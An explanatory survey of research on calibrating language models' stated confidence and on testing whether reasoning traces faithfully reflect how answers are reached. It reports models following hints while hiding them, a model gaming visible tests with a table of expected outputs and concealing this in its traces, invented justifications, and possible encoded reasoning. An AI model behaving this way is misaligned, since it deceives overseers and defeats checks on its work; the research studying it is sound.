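Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for reporting doubt. "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so it can write 100% every time without penalty.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions with supplied paragraphs. When asked for its confidence afterwards, the model nearly always gave a figure close to 100%, so its ECE on new questions was 0.37, the same as its error rate. Training had lowered ECE from 0.53, but only because it raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

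### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues' remedy is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence $q$ with its answer, and the reward for correctness is reduced by the squared error of that confidence. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

An answer given with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.96 if it is correct and −0.64 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.2, the scores are 0.36 and −0.04.

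Suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as in the section on calibration, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model scores highest on average when it states its confidence honestly. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer. If the *Marta Lind* has a 60% chance of dating from 1974 and a 30% chance of dating from 1976, answering 1974 with 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while answering 1976 with 30% confidence scores 0.09.

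The reward needs the correctness term. With squared error alone, answering 1974 with honest confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while giving an absurd year at zero confidence would earn 0. When Damani and colleagues trained on squared error alone, the model collapsed into empty or trivial answers at zero confidence, which are perfectly calibrated but never correct. The correctness term also needs enough weight. If a correct answer added only 0.5 to the reward, an honest answer would earn $p^2 - p/2$ on average, which is negative for $p$ between 0 and 0.5, so a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would again earn more on hard questions.

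### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. It charges $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Combined with the same reward for correctness, it gives an honest model an expected reward of

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

If the model gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0 confidence, its reward is 0. If it gives an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and reports 50%, its expected reward is $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. When its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be correct, the model therefore gets a higher expected reward by giving one it knows is wrong. Raising the reward for correctness lowers this threshold but can't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

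Damani and colleagues showed on a toy task that the choice of scoring rule can affect whether a model learns to answer or to abstain. The model saw up to five draws from five options and predicted the next draw, or answered −1 with zero confidence if it was unsure. When trained with the logarithmic score, it answered −1 nearly every time and got nothing right. When trained with squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

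The logarithmic version didn't collapse on real questions. It reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than RLCR. The toy prompt had described the strategy of giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, whereas on ordinary questions the model would have had to find it by chance. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and model size.

### RLCR on HotpotQA

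The main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs. The eight included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. The model wrote a reasoning trace, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

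The first three columns of results are for test questions that include both relevant paragraphs. The last three are averages over six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
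| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| with a probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| with answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicts whether the first model's answers are correct, so using it roughly doubles the compute. It comes close to RLCR on HotpotQA but is worse at separating correct from incorrect answers on other datasets.

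RLCR improved calibration on HotpotQA much more than it improved discrimination. Its Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the score of about 0.24 from stating 62% confidence for every answer. On test questions with paragraphs removed, RLCR had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training, and reached an AUROC of 0.80. A missing paragraph is probably easier to detect than a reasoning error when the evidence is complete.

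Strictly speaking, the model is trained to state the chance that its answer matches the answer key. For a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the key has "Lithuanian-born French". When the relevant paragraphs were removed, the RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4, which is wrong under exact matching. A model trained this way should learn to state lower confidence in answers that a person would accept but that don't match the key exactly.

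The RLCR model's calibration transferred unevenly to other datasets. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the model was right 12.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, much worse than the 0.09 of the ordinary model, whose constant near-certainty suited easy questions. If nearly all of the RLCR model's calibration error was overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Its confidence would then have been higher on the easier dataset, but by far less than its accuracy was.

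Results from a 7-billion-parameter model that writes about 250 tokens per question are weak evidence of how RLCR would work on a frontier model that reasons at length and uses tools. RLCR also needs answers that software can check. Its gains varied even between models of similar size. On HotpotQA, it cut ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

### Confidence values the model rarely produces

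One explanation for the weaker results is that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model produces during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from three open models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers also had high confidence. They call this starting distribution of confidence values the confidence prior.

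Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, but states a confidence of 0.95 in 999 out of 1,000 responses and 0.3 in the other one. With 32 attempts per question, as in Damani and colleagues' training, the calibrated value of 0.3 would appear on only about one such question in 32.

It would also have little effect on the model. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of stating confidence $c_i$, $\eta_i$ the score behind it in the softmax, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward. Then

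$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

so the update for a value shrinks with the probability of stating it. In this example, the push towards 0.3 is about 250 times weaker than it would be if the model stated the two values equally often.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, spreads out the stated values before reinforcement learning begins:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times. Suppose 30 of the answers are right, a success rate of 0.6.
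2. Each response gets a new confidence halfway between the success rate and its own correctness. Here that is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones, which still average 0.6.
3. The researchers draw equal numbers of responses for every confidence value. Without this step, 61% of the values would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. They fine-tune the model on the stated confidence in all of these responses, but on the reasoning and answer only where the answer was right.

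Adding this stage before RLCR on Qwen3-8B cut average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics sets and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight others. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on the mathematics sets and from 0.694 to 0.713 on the others, and accuracy rose slightly. The stage also improved results for four other ways of rewarding calibration. ECE fell whether confidence was stated as a percentage, a digit from 0 to 9 or one of the words "low", "medium" and "high", and it fell most with percentages in steps of one point.

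On the mathematics sets, Wang and colleagues found that RLCR without this stage raised average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. That result doesn't support their stronger claim that RLCR alone only shifts probability among a few dominant values and doesn't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. A concentrated prior seems to slow learning but not prevent it. Damani and colleagues' main model ended up using the whole confidence range without this preparation.

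Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also reduce accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, the model's analyses of its own uncertainty were generic, so they added a warm-up stage that fine-tuned it on 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on non-mathematical questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up. By reading the outputs, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its trace and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a reversible formatting habit.

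### A loss over every confidence value

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, remove the sampling of confidence values. The model answers a question, and the software reads the probability $\pi_i$ that it assigns to each confidence $c_i$ from 0% to 100%. The loss is the squared error that the model would incur on average if it drew its confidence from those probabilities:

$$\ell = \sum_i \pi_i\,(y - c_i)^2$$

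If a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to confidence levels of 0%, 50% and 100%, the loss is 0.675 when the answer is wrong and 0.175 when it is right. Fine-tuning on this loss requires a correctness label for each answer, but no repeated sampling or target confidence value.

Li and colleagues prove that their loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the confidence value closest to its true chance of being correct. For a model that is right two times in three on questions it can't tell apart, that value is 67. Fine-tuning the same model to write 100 after right answers and 0 after wrong ones would instead teach it to write 100 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise.

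Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained with this loss on HotpotQA and tested on that dataset and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5. Qwen may have improved less because it already put most of its probability on a few confidence values before training. Computing the loss exactly over every value removes sampling noise, but the derivative still contains the factor $\pi_i$ from Wang and colleagues' formula, so training pushes the model only weakly towards values with tiny probabilities.

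### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model could state its confidence before it starts reasoning, when it has seen only the question, or afterwards, when it has an answer to judge. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train both in *CALIBER*, with a separate target for each. If five of eight attempts at a question succeed, the target for the earlier confidence is 5/8 in all eight attempts. The target for the later confidence is 1 in the five successful attempts and 0 in the three failed ones.

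Training the earlier and later confidence together from the start failed. The algorithm compares attempts at the same question, and the target for the earlier confidence is the same in all of them, so its reward hardly varied and the other rewards outweighed it. The earlier confidence soon collapsed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained it alone for the first 400 of 500 steps on their 7-billion-parameter model and for the first 100 on their 30-billion-parameter model.

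They trained on mathematics, then tested the later confidence on new mathematics problems and on three other sets. In the "swapped" version, each confidence had the other's target. The ECEs were:

| Model | Training | Mathematics | GPQA (science) | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| | RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| | CALIBER, swapped | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |
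| | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B | Ordinary | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| | RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| | CALIBER, swapped | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.256 | 0.536 |
| | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

These results extend RLCR to a larger model, where it works well on mathematics but only partly elsewhere. On GPQA, the 30B model's accuracy was 59.9% after ordinary training, 58.0% after CALIBER and 42.8% after RLCR. A calibration reward that in theory does not reduce accuracy can therefore still coincide with a large drop in accuracy in an unfamiliar domain.

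The swapped version tests the idea best because it keeps both confidences and changes only their targets. Matched targets gave lower ECE than swapped ones in all six comparisons outside mathematics, but on mathematics the 7B model did slightly better with swapped targets. Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics problems to choose which training checkpoint to report, so every method's mathematics results look slightly better than they should.

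A model could again have low ECE even though its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. On mathematics, a simpler 30B version that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, so it had learned little more than its own average accuracy. CALIBER's AUROC on mathematics was 0.797.

Reasoning changed CALIBER's confidence only slightly. On the three other sets, it raised the 7B model's confidence by an average of 5 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when the answer was wrong. Much of the model's final confidence seems to come from its initial estimate of the question's difficulty.

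### Teaching a model to state a probe's estimate

The same pattern appears in the activations of reasoning models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on the activations just before the answer, using 10,000 trivia questions with known answers. For Qwen3-14B on new trivia questions, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On questions about less familiar people and places, the ECE was 0.014 for the probe and 0.529 for stated confidence.

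But the probe mainly identifies the questions that the model can answer. Among several answers to the same question, it ranked right ones above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.65, and picking the answer with the highest probe score was barely better than a majority vote.

Users who see only the model's text can't run a probe, so Xi and colleagues used the probe's scores to create training data. The model answered each question 20 times, and software replaced the confidence stated in each trace with the probe's score. Another model then rejected traces whose wording clashed with the new number, such as "definitely true" next to 35. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of the model on the remaining traces.

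The resulting model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on trivia and 0.113 on the other factual sets, where the original model's was 0.542. Labelling every trace with the question's average probe score gave a slightly lower ECE on the other sets, 0.099. This is consistent with probe scores that reflect differences between questions better than differences between individual answers.

Labels based on the share of the model's answers that were correct worked less well than the probe's scores, even though the share is a better estimate of accuracy. Xi and colleagues suggest that the share varies partly for reasons the activations don't encode, so a student can only memorise that part, whereas the probe's score is computed from the activations themselves. But if the probe misses a misconception, the student's stated confidence will be wrong too.

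### Several answers, each with a confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated 60% for 1974 leaves out the other candidates. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to give $K$ different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward counts the correct answers and subtracts the average squared error:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(q_k - y_k)^2$$

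For the ferry's launch year, the best response would list 1974 at 60% confidence, 1976 at 30% and 1971 at 10%. When only one answer can be right, a formatting rule limits the total to 100%.

Puri and colleagues tested this on DDXPlus, a set of patient descriptions for which several diagnoses may be plausible. They compared three answers from the new model with three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The new model found more of the plausible diagnoses (a score of 0.77, against 0.65) and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for a single answer from the RLCR model. This may be because the reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, the new model's first-answer accuracy was slightly higher, at 19% against 17%. A doctor deciding which tests to order might accept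 a less accurate first diagnosis in exchange for a more complete list, but someone who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off.

### The written analysis and the number

Models trained with RLCR explain their doubts before giving a confidence, and a reader could easily take the explanation as the source of the number. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of the reward and the analysis by adding or removing the analysis when they tested each model:

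| Training | Analysis written | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. The analysis helps somewhat, but removing it also leaves the model working in a format it wasn't trained on, which could explain part of the difference.

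In a second test, they trained classifiers to predict correctness from each model's response, with the stated confidence removed. Small classifiers did better on RLCR's responses, which contained an analysis, than on the ordinary model's. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well on both, probably because it could find the same weaknesses in the solution itself. So the analysis can make useful information explicit, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose its stated confidence.

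When the RLCR model wrote several analyses of the same answer, its confidence usually changed little, and averaging the confidence values improved the Brier score only modestly. The model may have largely evaluated the answer before writing the analysis, as Kumaran and colleagues found for models without traces, or the analyses may all have been alike. Adding a serious objection to an analysis and checking whether the confidence falls would help distinguish these explanations.

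A reasonable confidence score can also come with a false explanation. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the RLCR model gave an invented name with a confidence of 0.25. Its analysis stated that the awarding society's website didn't name the winner and that the society might not have given the award that year. The model had no access to the website, and the society did give the award that year.

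Xi and colleagues' relabelling creates a similar gap in the training data. In one trace, the model wrongly names York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with about 85% confidence "because I've heard this before". The software changed 85 to 66 but left the reason unchanged.

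## Definitions and tests of a faithful reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. An unfaithful trace can still be valid (its steps are correct), plausible (it persuades a reader) or legible (a reader can follow it). Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that evaluations should check faithfulness and validity as well as final answers.

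Suppose a ferry covers 45 km at 30 km/h and a model has to say how long the crossing takes. The prompt contains a note that gives an answer, and the model copies it. It could still write any of these traces first:

| Note | Trace | Valid | Plausible | Legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | "45 divided by 30 is 1.5 hours, which is 90 minutes." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80 minutes | "That takes 90 minutes in still water, and the current usually saves about 10." | No | Yes | Yes |
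| 80 minutes | "The ferry is blue, and blue ships take 80 minutes." | No | No | Yes |

None of these is faithful, because the answer came from the note. If a model instead does the division in its trace, writes "1.4 hours" by mistake and therefore answers 84 minutes, the trace is faithful but not valid.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, picture a reasoning run as a path from the prompt $P$ through the trace $C$ to the answer $A$:

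$$P \to C \to A$$

The prompt can also affect the answer through a shortcut, $P \to A$, that bypasses the trace. This is what happens when the model copies the note. In their framework, a faithful trace has three properties:

- Sufficiency: the trace settles the answer, so the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low. A trace that says only "I should consider the speed" isn't sufficient.
- Completeness: once someone has the trace, the prompt tells them nothing more about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C)$ is close to zero. If the answer follows the note but the trace is the same whatever the note says, the trace is incomplete.
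- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the trace, so changing the trace changes the answer. Reading the trace can't establish this. Someone has to intervene.

Jia and colleagues describe these properties as logically independent, but sufficiency implies completeness when both use the same probabilities. The mutual information equals $H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$, so it can't exceed $H(A \mid C)$.

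A trace can also have all three properties and still mislead. Suppose the model invents an argument for whatever figure the note gives, then bases its answer on that argument. The argument determines the answer, the prompt has no further effect on it, and changing the argument would change the answer. Yet the trace never mentions the note. The three properties concern how information reaches the answer, not whether the trace gives the real reason for it.

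### Planting a hint

The hint test checks completeness for one chosen influence. A researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that models' explanations left out the cues that had influenced the models' answers.

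Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint in multiple-choice exam and science questions. As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

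Young tested similar hints on 498 questions with 12 models whose weights are publicly available, and judged the traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, software counted any trace containing a phrase such as "the professor believes" as acknowledging the hint, and three other models voted on the rest.

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
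|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags list it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth type moved the hinted option to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of this comparison. The rates by model were:

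| Model | Phrases and panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
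| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints by one method and 82.6% by the other. Young says the rankings are stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B comes first by one and seventh by the other. Between methods, the professor hint moves from the second-lowest acknowledgment rate to the highest, probably because many traces mention the professor without admitting that the answer depends on the professor's opinion. This change also weakens the conclusion that models are least open about social pressure.

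DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possibly an updated model explain the gap. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, and GPT-oss-120B never mentioned it in a final answer.

### Changing the trace

Other tests change the trace and keep the prompt fixed. Lanham and colleagues ran four of these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's traces averaged four sentences, much shorter than the traces of today's reasoning models.

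Cutting a reasoning trace short shows when the answer becomes fixed. In one study, researchers cut each trace after every sentence and asked the model for an answer. Averaged over the cutting points, this answer differed from the original about 44% of the time on algebra problems but only 2% on easy school science questions. If the answer is already fixed halfway through, the rest of the trace didn't determine it. The text could still be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, so this test alone can't prove a trace unfaithful.

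One way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to insert a mistake. A second model wrote a wrong version of one sentence, and the first model continued from there. In one example, the correct reasoning calculates 24% of 30% as 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. A changed answer is good evidence that the model relied on the trace, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the sentence or corrected for the error.

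A model could in principle encode information in its choice of words without a human reader noticing, and paraphrasing the reasoning trace tests for this. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the opening of each trace without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed about the same. This is evidence against a code in the exact wording, but not against one in the order of the steps, which a paraphrase could leave unchanged.

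Replacing the trace with filler tests whether the model benefits just from having more tokens to process. Rows of dots as long as a normal trace did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone didn't explain why traces helped this model.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

A trace that explains the model's answer well should help a reader predict what the model will do on related questions. A trace that divides 45 by 30 implies that halving the ferry's speed will change the answer from 90 minutes to 180. If the model copied its answer from the note, its answer will still be 90 minutes. The test is to give the trace to a person or another model, ask for such predictions and compare them with the model's actual answers.

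This test can expose a false explanation without a planted hint, if the changed questions vary the real cause of the answer. The reader also needs to predict better with the trace than without it, because anyone who can do the sum would expect 180 anyway. Jia and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts (2026) that uses the test in training, rewarding traces that help a second model make these predictions.

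### From a missing hint to an unfaithful trace

The usual conclusion from the hint test depends on three premises, the last of which often goes unstated:

1. The hint changed the answer.
2. The trace does not mention the hint.
3. A faithful trace would mention whatever changed the answer.

The first premise can fail because answers vary between runs. Young ran each question once without a hint, so some switches may have been due to chance. Moving the hinted option to the top of the list produced a switch to that option in about 3% of runs. If chance alone produces switches at that rate, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches under the consistency hint. In those cases, the hint would have had no effect that the trace should have mentioned.

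The second premise depends on the judge. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a judge model that agreed with their own labels 80% of the time but identified only 31% of the traces that acknowledged the hint.

They also argue that a single trace may omit a hint that another would mention. They sampled 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces acknowledged the hint. With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. It barely rose for hints in metadata or visual markers. They take the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting rather than unfaithfulness. But sampling more traces always raises the chance of at least one mention. A model that mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its traces would also reach about 90% after 16 traces, and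 a user normally reads only one trace.

The third premise is the most disputed. Zaman and Srivastava reply that a short text can't report everything a network computes, so an omission makes a trace incomplete but not necessarily false. They support this with a swap. Let $x$ be the question without the hint, $c$ its usual trace and $c_h$ a trace written under the hint that doesn't mention it. With $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect of the hint is

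$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

If the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the usual trace and 0.35 after the swap, the indirect effect is 0.25. For the professor hint, the effect differed reliably from zero in all three small models on all three question sets. Some of the hint's influence therefore passed through the traces, so the answer wasn't already settled before the trace was written.

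They also ran two tests of whether the traces that had failed the hint test were necessary for the answer. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In the other test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, then checked whether its answer without a trace changed. At least half of the eligible traces from Llama 3.2 3B contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. A trace can be necessary for the answer and still omit what prompted it, so these results are consistent with the hint test.

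The reply works better for minor influences than for a hint that decided the answer. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to date the *Marta Lind* to 1976, but the model's trace cites only the hull number. A reader of the trace would expect the same answer without the hint, but the hint test has shown that the answer would have been different. The omission therefore misleads the reader about how the model behaves, even if the model did use the argument about the hull.

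Another objection is that planted hints are unlike ordinary use. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked a small reasoning model to judge moral dilemmas with and without a suggested verdict. They found at least one step that clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer in 58% of traces without the suggestion, but in only 15% of traces with it. The hint test may therefore mostly examine traces whose outcome was predictable from the start, which limits what acknowledgement rates imply about traces in general. However, users often state their own opinion in a question, so the professor hint is less artificial than a planted answer key.

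### When the model needs the trace

A model can copy a hint without any intermediate reasoning, but some tasks require it. Du and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues and a 2025 report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for the view that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well.

Nwadike and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, but some problems need more steps as the input grows, such as a search that must continue until it finds its target. A single pass isn't expected to solve these problems in general. The model can instead write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, so at least some of the work has to appear in the trace.

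Whether a task needs a trace depends on the model, and a more capable model may not need one where a weaker model does. Lanham and colleagues found that writing a trace changed the answers of their 175-billion-parameter model less often than those of a 13-billion-parameter one on seven of their eight question sets. They also found that the trace mattered less for easy sums than for hard ones.

Even when a model needs its trace to reach an answer, the trace can leave out an influence that doesn't require written steps. For example, a model might need its trace to calculate a ferry's annual fuel use, but choose between two plausible speeds because of a remark in the prompt. If the trace doesn't mention the remark, its arithmetic could still be faithful, but a reader wouldn't learn why the model chose that speed.

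### Which steps matter

A reader may also want to know which steps led to the answer. Du and colleagues measure a step's importance by having the model continue 50 times from just before it and 50 times from just after it. They then compare how often the continuations reach the original final answer:

$$\text{importance} = \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid \text{step included}) - \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid \text{before the step})$$

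They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it shifts this probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about checking for an error. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a sign error in a point's position and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers then asked language models to judge from the text alone which steps were consequential. Only about 2% of steps in the main test were, so they scored the models' rankings of the steps by average precision, which is about 0.02 for random guessing. Noise in the labels limits a perfect judge to roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that limit. Judges fine-tuned for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but 0.065 to 0.10 on those that ended in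 a right one. Wrong traces may be easier because their consequential step is often the one that states the answer.

The judges were language models, and most of the traces came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The measure also doesn't test whether a step is necessary. An essential calculation that the model reliably carries out gets zero importance, because continuations from before it would include it anyway. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also claim that larger models and reasoning modes effectively solve more problems before they start writing. They base this on the finding that a correct answer is likely from the first step onwards. But that estimate comes from continuations that include all the later reasoning, so it doesn't show that the model could answer correctly without that reasoning.

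### Training the answer to go through the trace

Jia and colleagues also tried to train models to produce more faithful traces. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the model's weights using signals from every token position. In their CoT Gradient method, the network runs as usual, but only positions in the trace contribute directly to the update. The method is meant to concentrate learning on the trace and weaken the shortcut from prompt to answer.

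In one experiment, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded based only on tests it could see. Whatever the training method, the model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its traces almost never revealed the table after ordinary training, but after CoT Gradient, a judge model found that nearly all the traces behind cheating solutions revealed it.

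They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on accuracy and led the model to follow wrong hints about as often. Explicit acknowledgement of the hint fell during ordinary training but held steady with CoT Gradient. A looser measure reached about 90% with CoT Gradient. If this measure only checks whether the hinted value appears in the trace, as in their arithmetic experiment, the result is weak evidence of acknowledgement, because a trace that follows the hint would contain that value whenever it states the model's answer.

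The disclosures can be misleading. In a published example from the programming task, the trace lists unusual inputs that the faulty program doesn't handle, then presents the table of expected outputs as a corrected version of the program. A reader could still catch the cheating from the table.

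## Reasoning traces compared with the model's internal states

The tests described so far change the prompt or the trace and check whether the answer changes. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also compare what the model writes at each point with what a probe decodes from the activations at that point. Suppose a trace opens with "I need to recall when the shipyard launched the *Marta Lind*", but a probe already decodes 1974, the answer the model gives forty lines later. This suggests that the opening is misleading but doesn't prove it, because 1974 may be only a first guess that the model is about to test, or the model may reach 1974 without using the information the probe decodes.

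### Decoding the answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working the answer out. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly needs recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. At points throughout each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

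- Probe: An attention probe combines the activations of all the tokens so far, learns which ones to weight most, and gives a probability for each option.
- Forced answer: Software ends the trace early, and the model has to give a letter at once.
- Text reader: Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the trace so far and names the option the model is heading for, or replies "N/A" if the text gives no sign. Its instructions tell it not to solve the question itself.

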